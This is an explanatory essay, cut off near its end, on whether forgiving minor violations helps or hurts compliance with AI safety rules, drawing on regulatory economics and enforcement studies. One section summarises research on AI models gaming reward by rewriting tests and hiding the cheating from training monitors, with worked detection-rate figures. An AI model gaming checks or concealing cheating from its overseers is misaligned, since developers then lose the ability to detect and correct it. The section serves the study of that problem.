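# Does Forgiving Minor Violations Help or Hurt Compliance with AI Safety Rules?

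## What counts as a minor violation, and what it means to forgive one

Forgiving enforcement, or leniency, means responding to a known violation with a smaller penalty than the rules allow, or with none. It is common. According to *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (Carrigan and Harrington, 2015), agencies generally take formal legal action over only a small percentage of violations and deal with the rest informally.

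Suppose a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models (a frontier AI developer, or lab) files a required safety evaluation with a regulator three days late. The tests were sound, the results were unremarkable and nobody was harmed. The regulator can fine the lab, send it a warning or take no action.

One prediction is that forgiving a missed deadline improves compliance. A lab that expects fair treatment will call the regulator before the next deadline passes, and may admit to things no inspector would have found. The rival prediction is that a lab forgiven for being three days late will eventually test whether it can be nine days late. Braithwaite combined both predictions in one theory in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, a paper he delivered in 1989. In his theory, firms motivated by profit will exploit a regulator who only persuades, while a regulator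 who mostly punishes will lose the goodwill of firms motivated by a sense of responsibility. He thought every firm has both motives and acts on different ones at different times, so a regulator cannot just sort labs into honest and dishonest ones and treat them accordingly.

### Four senses of "minor"

Someone who calls a late filing minor could mean that it did little harm, missed the requirement by very little, broke a procedural rule rather than a substantive one, or was unintentional. Lawmakers and agencies use all four senses, often mixing them.

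Florida defines minor violations by harm. Under the statute in the Florida Senate's *Notice of noncompliance; designation of minor violation of rules* (2017), a violation is minor if it does no economic or physical harm to a person, does not damage public health, safety or welfare, and creates no significant threat of such harm. The threat condition matters because a violation can risk harm without causing any. The US Environmental Protection Agency emphasizes potential harm in its penalty policy for hazardous waste (EPA, 2020). Its staff do not reduce a penalty because a violation turned out to be harmless, since polluters rarely control whether their pollution hurts anyone. By that reasoning, the late lab gets little credit because nobody was harmed. Its violation is judged by what could have gone wrong in the three days, which is not much if the model sat unused on a server, but a good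 deal if customers already had it.

EPA uses a separate scale to grade how far a violation deviates from the requirement. A waste site with no written closure plan deviates in a major way, while a site whose plan leaves out one small cleaning step deviates in a minor way. Some agencies set numerical thresholds. NMED (2017), New Mexico's environment department, rates the deviation as minor when up to 10% of a site's waste containers lack labels and as major when 60% or more do.

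EPA staff set starting penalties using a nine-cell grid that combines a violation's potential for harm with how far it deviates from the rule. Each cell has its own penalty range. In the policy's printed grid, a violation with major potential for harm but only minor deviation draws $12,100 to $16,499, while one with minor potential for harm and major deviation draws $1,650 to $3,299. A small deviation can therefore draw a penalty several times larger than a big one if its potential for harm is greater.

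Some laws that protect small firms from fines treat a violation as minor because it is procedural. Washington State's *Violations of state law or agency rule by small businesses*, as published by FindLaw, defines a paperwork violation as a breach of any requirement to collect, post or keep information, and provides for waiving the penalty the first time. Regulators of dangerous industries are much stricter. EPA counts a failure to keep groundwater monitoring results among the breaches that can merit substantial penalties. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Enforcement Policy* treats even an accidental failure to report as important, because the commission and the plants both monitor safety largely through records and reports, although it lets staff treat a late report more lightly than a missing one. AI safety rules resemble the nuclear case more than the small-business one. Most of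 a lab's duties consist of running tests, recording the results and reporting them, so a regulator who treated procedural breaches as minor would treat nearly every breach as minor.

Intent also matters in classifying a violation. The NRC treats careless disregard as wilful, along with deliberate violation, and a minor violation stops being minor if a plant operator refuses to correct it within a reasonable time. California's waste law is stricter. Under Public.Law's *Public Resources Code section 40150.2*, a minor violation may be procedural or substantive, but it may not be knowing or chronic, injure anyone or seriously threaten to, require an emergency response, or benefit the violator economically, whether through lower costs or a competitive advantage. Many breaches of AI safety rules would fail that last condition. For example, a lab that releases its model on schedule while the safety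 evaluation runs late gains time on its competitors, so its lateness would not be minor under the Californian test.

A breach can be a small departure from a rule and still risk serious harm. In an example from the EPA, the owner of a hazardous waste site must set aside money in trust to pay for closing it, using wording identical to the regulation's. If a seemingly inconsequential change of phrase alters the legal effect, the money may not be available when the site closes, and EPA staff would rate the potential for harm as major.

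A skipped test can also look minor and have serious consequences. Suppose a lab runs only nineteen of its twenty planned evaluations because an employee forgot one. The deviation is small, procedural and accidental. But if the missing evaluation was the one that checks whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model can, the lab will release a dangerous system without knowing it. Nobody can tell at the time whether the omission is harmless, because that depends on the result of the skipped test.

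For the question of forgiveness, the most useful definition of a minor violation is a narrow version of the harm sense, a breach that causes little or no direct harm by itself, such as a late report or an incomplete test record. The regulator has to judge separately what the breach might conceal.

### Ways of letting a violation pass

The most lenient response to a minor violation is to ignore it, and the next is to issue a warning. The OECD's *Criterion 4. Responsive regulation*, part of a toolkit for inspectorates, recommends that legislation let agencies decline to punish violations that pose very little risk. Florida's agencies must issue a warning as their first response to a minor violation, and it has to name the rule, explain how to comply, allow a reasonable time to do so and carry no fine. Neither ignoring a violation nor warning about it costs the firm anything, but a warning shows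 the firm that the regulator noticed. A lab that files late and hears nothing cannot tell whether the regulator forgave the violation or missed it.

A cure period is a fixed time in which a firm can correct a violation and escape the penalty. New York offers one to small businesses for first-time paperwork violations and trivial violations, under a statute reproduced on FindLaw. A tolerance band is a margin beyond the legal limit within which the enforcer does not act, so the firm need not correct anything. For example, a regulator might never pursue filings less than a week late.

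Regulators can also reduce the penalty when a firm self-reports, meaning it discloses its own violation before the regulator finds it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) quotes the UK data protection regulator's assurance that it will take self-reporting into account when it decides how to respond. That promise is fairly loose. A firmer one is a safe harbour, a rule that reduces or removes penalties for anyone who meets stated conditions, such as prompt disclosure and correction.

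It matters a lot whether firms know about the leniency beforehand. Florida's agencies must publish a list of the rules whose violation counts as minor, so businesses can look up which breaches will bring a notice and no fine. The European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025) similarly announced that AI labs that signed the EU's code of practice but did not carry out every commitment immediately could expect the Commission's AI Office to treat them as acting in good faith. Announced leniency is fair and predictable, but it also lets firms see where the real limit lies. A lab that knows it can file up to seven days late without penalty can plan to file on the seventh day.

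When officials decide case by case, firms find it harder to plan around the rules, but the results depend more on the officials' judgment. Carrigan and Harrington repeat the standard warning that discretion can lead to corruption, discrimination and capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. Under CalCUPA's *Violation Classification Guidance Sheet* (2020), Californian hazardous-materials inspectors should consider intent, past record and any pattern of neglect when they classify a violation, and should disregard how pleasant or cooperative the people on site are. The risk that friendliness will sway officials is probably greater with AI labs than with waste sites, since there are few labs and the same officials will deal with the same staff year after year.

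Leniency can also be conditional or unconditional. FindLaw's *Small Entity Enforcement Policies Under Section 223* describes a US Coast Guard waiver programme for small firms, in which hearing officers must hear evidence that the violator has corrected the fault before they waive a penalty. Such conditions need checking, since a conditional pardon that nobody follows up is in practice unconditional. The OECD accordingly wants inspectorates to go back after issuing a warning.

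### Three styles of enforcement

Deterrence-based enforcement uses penalties to make violations unprofitable. The necessary penalty depends on the detection probability, the chance that the enforcer notices a given violation. Carrigan and Harrington explain that if inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty should be twice as large as if they caught every one. A regulator of this school would fine the late lab promptly. Critics object that inspectors working this way drift towards the rules that are easiest to check. Braithwaite warned of a "barren legalism" that focuses on simple, visible violations and neglects the underlying problems. It is much easier to see that an evaluation was filed late than to see whether it was any good. Braithwaite (2018) adds that punishment, or the threat of it, sometimes provokes defiance and makes further offences more likely.

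Cooperative enforcement relies first on advice, persuasion and time to correct violations, and keeps legal action for last. A cooperative regulator would ask the lab what delayed the evaluation and perhaps help it plan the next one. This approach can fit the remedy to the firm, and it gives the firm less reason to hide its problems. But it risks capture, and it can also become an excuse for doing little. May and Winter, whose work on Danish farm regulation Carrigan and Harrington summarise, associate this style with low effort and haphazard enforcement, and call the inspectors who practise it "token enforcers".

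Responsive regulation starts with persuasion and escalates to penalties only if a firm does not correct itself. Braithwaite drew it as a pyramid. Most enforcement happens at the base, where officials persuade. The steps above it are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the firm's licence and finally its revocation. He wanted many steps because the threat of a single drastic sanction is hard to believe. A broadcasting regulator whose only weapon is to take a station off the air will almost never use it, and the station's managers know that. The scheme also includes forgiveness, since the regulator returns to cooperation once the firm does.

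The evidence for responsive regulation is less settled than its popularity suggests. The OECD toolkit refers to "strong evidence" that it works better than punishing every violation uniformly, but Carrigan and Harrington found limited consensus in the research on which strategy most often gets results. Braithwaite himself offered the pyramid as a theory that needed fieldwork. Two of his premises bear on AI and are in tension. He argued that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, but also that persuasion works best with severe sanctions in reserve.

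### Promises and legal duties

Regulators can only forgive violations they could have punished, and there is sometimes little they could punish an AI lab for. A safety framework is a lab's published statement of how it will manage severe risks from its models. It sets out which dangerous capabilities the lab will test for, at what threshold it will act, and what safeguards it will then apply. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

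A framework is a voluntary commitment unless a law backs it. A lab that misses a testing deadline it set for itself may be embarrassed, but no authority can fine it, and the lab is free to change the deadline. If the duty is a legal one, a public authority can demand compliance and impose a penalty, and leniency means withholding that penalty. Legislators can make a lab's voluntary commitments legally binding. Under the Californian law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity.

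Breaches of legally binding rules can still go unnoticed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessment of whether labs follow their frameworks has been limited so far, partly because little information is public and no standardised external audits exist. Labs are also tempted to comply only on paper. Schuett, whose argument *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* relays, attributes this to the high cost of pausing development.

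### Why counting violations misleads

The number of recorded violations depends on both how many violations firms commit and what share of them are recorded. Comparing that number before and after a regulator adopts forgiveness therefore doesn't show, on its own, whether forgiveness works.

Suppose a lab commits twenty minor violations in a year and the regulator learns of five. The regulator then promises leniency for self-reports. The next year the lab commits twelve and the regulator learns of nine, most of them from the lab itself. The official record shows an 80% rise in violations, although the actual number fell by 40%.

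More inspection can distort the figures in the same way. Carrigan and Harrington describe a study by Magat and Viscusi of US pulp and paper mills, in which each inspection cut average pollutant discharges by about 20% and also led the mills to report their discharges more often. Data on US oil spills are harder to interpret. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of reported spills rose while the volume of oil per spill fell. Ships may have had more small accidents, or crews may have reported small accidents they once left unreported, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

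A clean record is not reliable evidence of compliance either. Carrigan and Harrington note that some workplaces have low injury rates because of inaccurate reporting. Leniency can also shorten the record. NRC inspectors do not normally document minor violations in their reports, so a count based on those reports will miss them. Firms can also limit what they record about themselves. Reed and colleagues point out that careful monitoring produces evidence a regulator can use against a firm, and that a firm can plead ignorance if it monitors minimally.

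Records can overstate or understate the true number of violations, so a change in recorded violations after a regulator becomes lenient is not evidence of whether leniency worked. Better tests use measurements that don't depend on the firm reporting honestly, such as the amount of oil in the water or a discharge sample that the inspector takes. For an AI lab, the closest equivalent would be an outside evaluator who reruns the safety tests and compares the results with what the lab filed.

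## What models of enforcement predict

### The expected penalty

In the simplest economic model of enforcement, a firm compares the cost of complying with the expected penalty for not complying, which is the detection probability p multiplied by the fine F. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction. The expected penalty is $100, so a firm that cares only about money will comply if compliance costs less than that.

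In this model, forgiveness can only weaken compliance. Suppose filing a safety evaluation on time would cost a lab $60,000 in overtime, the fine for lateness is $500,000, and the regulator notices one late filing in five. The expected penalty is $100,000, so the lab pays the overtime. If the regulator forgives half of the late filings it notices, the expected penalty falls to $50,000 and the lab files late.

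The regulator could restore deterrence by doubling the fine, and fines cost little to impose. But *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of the economics of enforcement, lists several obstacles to setting every fine as high as possible. Statutes often cap fines, and huge fines that agencies rarely impose can seem arbitrary. A company also can't pay more than it owns, and some corporations exploit this by moving their riskiest operations into subsidiaries with few assets.

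Stigler also objected that maximum penalties remove the reason to keep an offence small. If a thief loses a hand for stealing $5, he might as well steal $5,000. Economists call the added deterrence against the larger offence marginal deterrence. A flat $500,000 fine for lateness has the same flaw, because a lab that has already missed the deadline by a day pays nothing extra for missing it by two months. Heyes explains that the level of the penalty affects whether a firm violates at all, but once the firm has decided to violate, only the rate at which the penalty grows affects how large the violation is.

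Marginal deterrence is therefore an argument for going easy on minor violations. If the largest fine is capped, the regulator can only widen the gap between fines for small and large breaches by lowering the fines for small ones. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, found that when a regulator monitors every level of an activity at the same rate, the best penalty schedule makes some very minor acts legal and, for less harmful acts, raises the expected penalty more slowly than the harm.

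The argument depends on penalties rising with the severity of the violation, and in practice they may not. *Profiting from Pollution*, a study of civil violations of the US Clean Air Act, estimates that 36% of them were profitable even after the fine. Profitability rose with the size of the violation, and almost every large one was profitable. A regulator with such penalties could forgive every small violation and still have no marginal deterrence, because firms would still profit more from large violations.

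Stigler also offered a reason to treat first offences lightly. A first-time offender may have broken the rule almost by accident and be very unlikely to do it again, in which case a heavy penalty achieves little. He compared sentencing to statistical sampling, because the authority estimates an offender's lasting tendency to offend from the behaviour it has observed. A regulator can learn much more about a lab from four late filings than from one.

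### A repeated game between firm and agency

A regulator and a lab deal with each other for years, and each can respond to what the other did last time. The expected-penalty model leaves this out because it treats each violation as a separate gamble. *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) models this kind of relationship as a repeated game.

Scholz based his payoffs loosely on two Californian pollution cases. In one district, the agency let a firm change its production process instead of installing the scrubber the law required, and emissions fell further at lower cost. In another, a firm fought a similar rule in court for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it badly. Scholz added two hypothetical outcomes, one in which an evasive firm deceives a trusting agency and one in which a strict agency lets a firm pay for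 its own solution and then demands the scrubber as well. The table gives the firm's yearly cost and the yearly cut in pollution.

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces strictly |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | $2 million, 100 tons | $4 million, 125 tons |
| Firm evades | $1 million, 50 tons | $3 million, 75 tons |

If they meet only once, the firm saves $1 million by evading, whatever the agency does, and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the firm does. So the firm evades and the agency is strict. The firm then spends $3 million and the agency gets 75 tons, when both would have preferred $2 million and 100 tons. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best move leaves both worse off.

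Cooperation becomes possible when the agency and the firm deal with each other repeatedly. Scholz proposed that the agency play tit for tat. It starts out flexible, and in each later round it is flexible if the firm complied in the previous round and strict if the firm evaded. A firm that evades then saves $1 million in the first year but pays an extra $1 million in every later year that it keeps evading. Whether evasion is worthwhile depends on w, the present value of a dollar received or paid next year. Complying forever costs 2/(1 − w) million dollars and evading forever costs 1 + 3w/(1 − w) million, so complying is cheaper whenever w is above 0.5.

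Scholz thought most firms would easily meet that condition. He put the cost of capital for an ordinary corporation at about 20%, which corresponds to a w of 0.8. At that value, the present cost to the firm is $10 million if it always complies, $13 million if it always evades, and about $11.7 million if it evades every other year.

In tit for tat, forgiveness matters as much as punishment. A firm that evaded last year faces a strict agency this year whatever it does, and complying costs it $4 million, while evading again costs $3 million. It will pay the extra million only because compliance brings back flexible treatment next year. Scholz contrasts this with a "trigger strategy", in which the agency permanently stops cooperating with any firm that has too many minor evasions on its record. This might prevent a lot of petty cheating, but a firm that has permanently lost the agency's cooperation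 has no reason to reform.

Forgiveness in this game follows punishment and correction, so it is quite different from letting a first violation pass. But Scholz's flexible agency also overlooks trivial technical breaches by firms that are meeting the purpose of the rule, which saves those firms money. In a second numerical example, firms cooperate only if w is above 0.67. If flexible treatment cuts their costs by 10%, the threshold drops to 0.23, so even fairly short-sighted firms cooperate.

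The strategy fails with firms that care little about next year, such as those close to bankruptcy, which Scholz mentions. A lab racing a competitor to release a model might behave the same way if its managers believe that whoever wins this year will dominate the market afterwards. The strategy also fails if the agency values good relations too highly. With these payoffs, once political support for going easy is worth more to the agency than preventing 25 tons of pollution, the agency will be flexible no matter what the firm does, so the firm will always evade.

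The agency also can't stop punishing just because most firms behave well. Scholz cites Chester Bowles, who drew on his experience at the US wartime price-control office to estimate that about 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would always try to break it. He thought the other 75% would comply as long as they believed the government would punish the 5%.

### When the regulator gets it wrong

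Tit for tat works well when the agency can see what the firm did, but inspectors sometimes misread evidence, and careful firms have accidents. Suppose that in one year out of ten the agency mistakes an accident for evasion. Under strict retaliation, a firm that always tries to comply then pays $4 million instead of $2 million the following year, which raises its average annual cost to $2.2 million. If the firm also plays tit for tat, it responds to the undeserved crackdown by evading, the agency cracks down again, and the two can keep retaliating indefinitely after a single mistake.

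The agency can avoid this by sometimes letting an apparent violation go, but a calculating firm will notice. With Scholz's payoffs, if the agency overlooks a share g of evasions at random, a firm that always evades pays $1 million in the first year and an average of $(3 − 2g) million in each later year. With a w of 0.8, that becomes cheaper than complying once g exceeds 0.375, so the agency can forgive up to three evasions in eight before honest firms would do better by cheating.

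An evasion the agency misses has the same effect on the firm's costs as one it forgives, so both count toward the limit on how many evasions can go unpunished before the firm does better by evading. An agency that misses 30% of evasions can forgive only about one in ten of those it catches. If it misses 40%, the firm does better by evading even when the agency punishes every evasion it catches. The exact figures depend on Scholz's illustrative payoffs, but in general an agency has less room to forgive the violations it catches when violations are harder to detect.

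Slow detection has a similar effect. Scholz represents uncertainty as a longer wait before the agency knows what the firm did. If the wait grows from one year to two, w falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the share of evasions the agency can forgive drops from about 37% to 22%. At four years, w is about 0.41, below the 0.5 that cooperation needs.

Agencies try to compensate by looking for other signs of good faith. According to Scholz, inspectors consider managers' attitude and competence and the condition of visible equipment, but these signs can mislead. He reports that many US workplace-safety inspectors, interviewed for an earlier study, recalled at least one firm that had earned relaxed inspections by cooperating and then exploited their trust to evade the rules in secret.

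### Light inspection as a reward

Many firms comply even though inspections are rare and fines are small, which is hard to explain with the expected-penalty model. Harrington's 1988 model, described by Cason and Gangadharan (2006) in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, offers one explanation. The regulator divides firms into a lightly watched group and a closely watched group. A firm caught violating in the lightly watched group moves to the closely watched one, and a firm found complying there has some chance of moving back.

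The numbers in Cason and Gangadharan's laboratory test of the model show why this can work. Inspectors visit firms in the lightly watched group 20% of the time, and the fine is 50. They visit firms in the closely watched group 50% of the time, and the fine is 300. Complying costs 200 per period, and a closely watched firm that is found complying has a 90% chance of moving to the lightly watched group. Even under close watch, the expected fine is only 150, so a firm that considered only the current period would violate in both groups.

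A firm that looks ahead will do something else. Suppose it violates while lightly watched and complies while closely watched, and let L and C be its total expected costs starting from each group. Each period there is a 10% chance that the game ends, so the firm multiplies future costs by 0.9. Under close watch its chance of release each period is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, which gives two equations:

L = 10 + 0.9 × (0.8L + 0.2C)

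C = 200 + 0.9 × (0.55C + 0.45L)

Solving for L and C gives about 599 and 877. The next table compares the cost of this policy, for a firm that starts under close watch, with the costs of always complying and of never complying. It also shows the effect of lowering the chance of release from 90% to 10%.

| Firm's policy | Cost with 90% chance of release | Cost with 10% chance of release |
|---|---|---|
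| Always comply | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Never comply | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Comply only under close watch | 877 | 1,737 |

A closely watched firm with a good chance of release complies in order to return to the lightly watched group, even though complying costs 50 more per period than the expected fine. If release becomes unlikely, the extra cost is no longer worth paying and the firm never complies. A regulator that refuses to forgive therefore loses compliance from the firms it watches most closely.

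The reward in this scheme is the leniency shown to the lightly watched group. If inspectors visited that group just as often and fined it just as heavily, a firm under close watch would gain nothing by moving into it and would go back to comparing 200 with 150.

In this example, the firm spends about 69% of its time in the lightly watched group and breaks the rule throughout. It still complies more than it would if the same number of inspections were spread evenly. Inspectors would then visit about 29% of the time, and even with the 300 fine the expected penalty would be only 88, so the firm would never comply.

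Whether that tradeoff is acceptable depends on the rule. A regulator can tolerate a lab that files late most years and on time when under scrutiny, but not one that follows the same pattern with tests of dangerous capabilities, because moving the lab to the closely watched group afterwards would not recall a model it had already released.

Harrington's scheme also has to let firms leave the closely watched group even when inspectors make mistakes. Cason and Gangadharan mention a version by Greenberg that adds a group for habitual offenders, which no firm can leave. This version greatly reduces violations if inspectors never make mistakes. But if they sometimes classify a compliant firm as a violator, every firm eventually ends up in that group, and the regulator has to inspect all of them in every period.

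Later work casts doubt on whether Harrington's rule is the best way to use inspections. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that a regulator needs fewer inspections if it moves firms into the closely watched group at random and lets them out only when an inspection finds them complying. The regulator then doesn't need to look for violations in the lightly watched group, so it tolerates every violation there.

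Shimshack and Ward (2018) raise a more basic objection to leniency for firms with good records. Threatening firms that rarely violate takes few resources, because the regulator seldom has to carry out the threat. When they applied this reasoning to the US Clean Water Act, they found that an additional sanction aimed at infrequent violators deterred ten times as many violations as one aimed at frequent violators. The difference arose because the threat took fewer resources to maintain, not because infrequent violators were more responsive to it. A regulator with limited staff may therefore waste its most efficient threat by forgiving occasional offenders.

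### How large a discount for confession?

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) asked how large the discount for self-reporting should be. A firm that has broken a rule can report the violation and pay a guaranteed penalty r, or keep quiet and face a penalty F with probability p. It will report if r is no more than the expected penalty, pF.

If a lab that misses a filing deadline faces a fine (F) of $500,000 and a one-in-five chance (p) of detection, its expected penalty is $100,000. If the regulator charges $100,000 for a violation that the lab reports, the lab is willing to report it. This discount of $400,000, or F(1 − p), doesn't weaken deterrence, because a lab deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay $100,000 whether or not it reports. The regulator gains because it no longer has to investigate firms that report themselves.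 Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

A discount larger than that does weaken deterrence. If the regulator charges nothing for reported violations, the lab can save $60,000 in overtime by filing late, then report itself and pay no fine. The model supports large discounts for self-reports but not complete forgiveness, at least for breaches that a firm could have prevented at some cost.

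The right discount also depends on how likely the regulator was to find out anyway. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a criminal who confesses, whose punishment should be reduced a lot if the police have little evidence and only a little if they already have a strong case. If the regulator would find a breach only 2% of the time, the lab will report it only if the penalty is $10,000 or less, a discount of 98%. Self-reporting doesn't fix weak detection here, because the lab expects to pay only $10,000 whether it reports or not, and it will commit any breach worth more to it than that.

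If reporting a minor violation exempted a firm from inspection, a firm could report one to hide a more serious violation. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the regulator prevents this by continuing to inspect firms that report minor violations. Suppose the maximum fine is $500,000, and a firm that reports its own violation pays $100,000 for the most serious kind and $10,000 for a minor one. The regulator should inspect 20% of the firms that report nothing and about 18% of those that report a minor violation, and it need not inspect those that report the most serious kind. A lab that reports a late test should therefore get a lower penalty for the lateness but be almost as likely to be inspected as a lab that reports nothing.

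In practice, many firms that would gain from confessing don't confess. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that discounts are often too small and that some firms underestimate their chance of being caught or don't realise they have broken a rule. Other firms know their violations are unusually hard to detect, so a discount based on the average detection probability won't persuade them to confess, even though these may be the violations a regulator most wants to hear about.

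Very small violations may not be worth reporting, because the regulator has to process each report. If examining a lab costs the regulator $20,000 and it examines one lab in five, each report saves it $4,000 on average. But it must also process penalties for the four in five reporting labs that it would otherwise never have examined. Kaplow and Shavell's formula implies that reporting saves money only if processing each penalty costs less than $5,000.

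Landeo and Spier (2018), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Ordered Leniency*, extend the idea to harm that several parties cause together. In their model, each party's penalty discount depends on the order in which they report, so each tries to report before the others and the harm is detected sooner. Such a rule could matter if two labs share responsibility for a breach, but it has no use when one lab acts alone.

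### What a tolerance band does

A tolerance band changes what firms aim for. Suppose the legal limit is 100 and the regulator's measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. A cautious firm that accepts a 2.3% risk of a reading that brings a penalty will keep its true level two standard deviations, or 4 units, below the point where the regulator acts.

A firm that aims for 96 when the regulator acts on any reading above the legal limit of 100 will aim for 101 when the regulator acts only above 105. The 5-unit tolerance raises the firm's target by 5 units, so the firm now deliberately exceeds the limit by 1 unit.

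The band also protects firms that obey the law. A firm with a true level of exactly 100 is compliant, but a regulator that acts on any reading above 100 will penalise it half the time. If the regulator acts only on readings above 105, that risk falls to 0.6%. Heyes notes that firms with low compliance costs may respond to the risk of a wrongful penalty by doing more than the law requires, as the firm that aims for 96 does. Its extra caution may benefit the public, but the firm pays for it because the regulator's measurements are imprecise.

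Most of this band does no harm. If the regulator acted only above 104, the same firm would aim for exactly 100, so 4 of the 5 units just offset the measurement error. The fifth lets the firm aim 1 unit over the limit. If better instruments cut the standard deviation to 1 and the regulator still acted only above 105, the firm would aim for 103. A band that is reasonable when measurements are poor therefore encourages violations when they improve.

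Errors also affect how strongly penalties push firms towards compliance. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, examiners wrongly clear some violators and wrongly convict some compliant firms, and both mistakes reduce the difference between what a violator and a complier can expect to pay. Applied to the tolerance example, this produces a mixed result:

| Firm's true level | Chance of penalty if action starts above 100 | Chance of penalty if action starts above 105 |
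|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 0.6% |
| 102 | 84% | 7% |
| 106 | 99.9% | 69% |

Without the band, cutting emissions from 106 to 100 lowers the firm's chance of a penalty by 50 percentage points. With the band, the same cut lowers it by 69 points. Cutting emissions from 102 to 100, however, lowers the chance by 34 points without the band and by only 6 with it. The band therefore strengthens marginal deterrence against serious violations but removes most of the deterrence against slight ones. Inspection data can help show whether real firms move up to the edge of a tolerance band.

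For AI labs, the case for a tolerance band depends on what the rule measures. A model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities can vary from run to run, so some allowance for error makes sense. A regulator could also average several runs. Averaging four independent measurements halves the standard deviation, so a lab that faces action for any score above 100 could aim for 98 instead of 96. But a filing date has no measurement error, so this argument doesn't support a grace period for late paperwork.

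### When penalties encourage hiding

Firms can lower their probability of being detected, which the models so far treat as outside their control. Heyes describes an earlier model of his in which firms spend money to make themselves harder to inspect. A factory might set up clean showpiece areas so that an inspector is less likely to sample the dirty ones. More frequent inspections or higher penalties make this spending more worthwhile and can increase pollution. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect, because the clean areas no longer mislead inspectors. He concludes that regulators should inspect less often and more thoroughly than the standard models recommend.

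Heyes also reviews Kambhu's work on firms that hire lawyers to reduce their fines. A stricter standard exposes a violating firm to a larger fine, so it gains more from hiring a good lawyer. The lawyer reduces what the firm pays for each unit of violation, so the firm has less reason to clean up. In Kambhu's model, relaxing the standard improves the behaviour of firms that were already breaking it. The result depends on his assumptions, but it gives a reason for informal tolerance that does not depend on fairness or goodwill.

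*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) studies concealment by AI models during training and does not cover the companies that build them. In reinforcement learning, a developer lets a model try different behaviours and rewards the successful ones, which makes them more common. A model can sometimes earn the reward by cheating, for example by rewriting the tests that check its code. The developer can withhold the reward whenever a monitor detects cheating, but cheating that the monitor misses still earns it.

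Let the reward be 1, and suppose that cheating reduces it by k and hiding the cheating reduces it by a further c. The monitor detects open cheating with probability d<sub>O</sub> and hidden cheating with the lower probability d<sub>K</sub>. The expected return is then 1 − d<sub>O</sub> − k for open cheating and 1 − d<sub>K</sub> − c − k for hidden cheating. Hiding is the better choice whenever d<sub>O</sub> − d<sub>K</sub> is greater than c, which means that hiding lowers the expected penalty by more than c.

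Suppose the monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating, and k and c are both 0.05. Open cheating then yields 0.05 and hidden cheating yields 0.60. Giving up yields nothing, so training favours hidden cheating on tasks that the model can't solve honestly. As the model switches from open to hidden cheating, the share of these tasks that the monitor flags falls from 90% to 30%, and the developer may think the problem is mostly fixed. This penalty alone would remove the cheating only if the monitor caught more than 90% of the hidden kind.

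The penalty works better on tasks the model is confident it can solve, because honest work can earn more reward there than hidden cheating. Hochberg also considers adding a fine to the lost reward. The fine makes hidden cheating even more attractive relative to open cheating, but a large enough fine can deter both if the monitor flags hidden cheating more often than honest work. In his main example, the fine would have to exceed 8.7 times the reward.

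Hochberg finds two alternatives that don't always favour concealment. The developer can repair the test so that cheating earns nothing, even if undetected. Or the developer can reward the model for reporting that it can't solve a task, as long as the reward exceeds what hidden cheating would earn and the developer checks enough reports to discourage false ones. The second remedy resembles a discount for self-reporting, since each makes honesty at least as rewarding as silence.

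The evidence for the model is limited. Hochberg reanalysed 266 training runs from an earlier experiment, in which coding models could pass a visible test while failing hidden ones. Large gaps between visible and hidden test results became less common as penalties increased, from 46 of 86 runs at the lowest penalty to 13 of 90 at the highest. He accepts that these data don't show penalties increasing concealment. His result describes the conditions under which hiding would be advantageous, but he has not shown how often they arise.

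Comparing model training to the regulation of a firm is useful for one point, that a penalty on detected violations rewards whatever escapes detection, but the two differ in several other ways. Hidden cheating by a model may spread only after many rounds of training, whereas a company's managers can read a new rule and decide to hide their violations before the first inspection. Hiding is usually riskier for a company, because employees may know what happened and can tell the regulator, and the law can punish the cover-up separately from the original breach. But a company can also hide a violation easily by never running the test that would have produced the evidence.

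Regulators also have much less control over rewards than developers do. A developer can fix a faulty test so that cheating is no longer rewarded, but a regulator can't easily take back the customers a lab wins by releasing its model before the safety evaluation is finished.

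## What controlled experiments found

The experiments discussed here test forgiving enforcement only indirectly. Researchers varied how often inspectors visit, what a regulator writes in its letters, whether a small fine exists, and how easily a violator can return to good standing. In the most direct test, which none of them quite ran, a regulator would take firms that had all committed the same minor violation, fine a randomly chosen half, let the rest off with a warning, and have outsiders measure what both groups did next.

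### More inspections without more penalties

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) reports a two-year trial that the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat began in 2009. The researchers selected 960 small and medium-sized plants in highly polluting industries and randomly assigned 481 of them to extra inspections. Each of the 481 got at least one visit a year and had a 66% chance of another in each of the next three quarters. New inspection teams received a random list of plants every morning, so local officials couldn't choose where the extra visits went. The pollution limits, the penalties and the officials who decided whether to punish stayed the same.

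Plants in the comparison group had 1.40 inspections a year and the others had 3.24. Inspectors found many more plants over the limit and cited them more than twice as often. They also sent more letters threatening closure. But the regulator did not significantly increase how often it closed plants, cut off their electricity or ordered new equipment.

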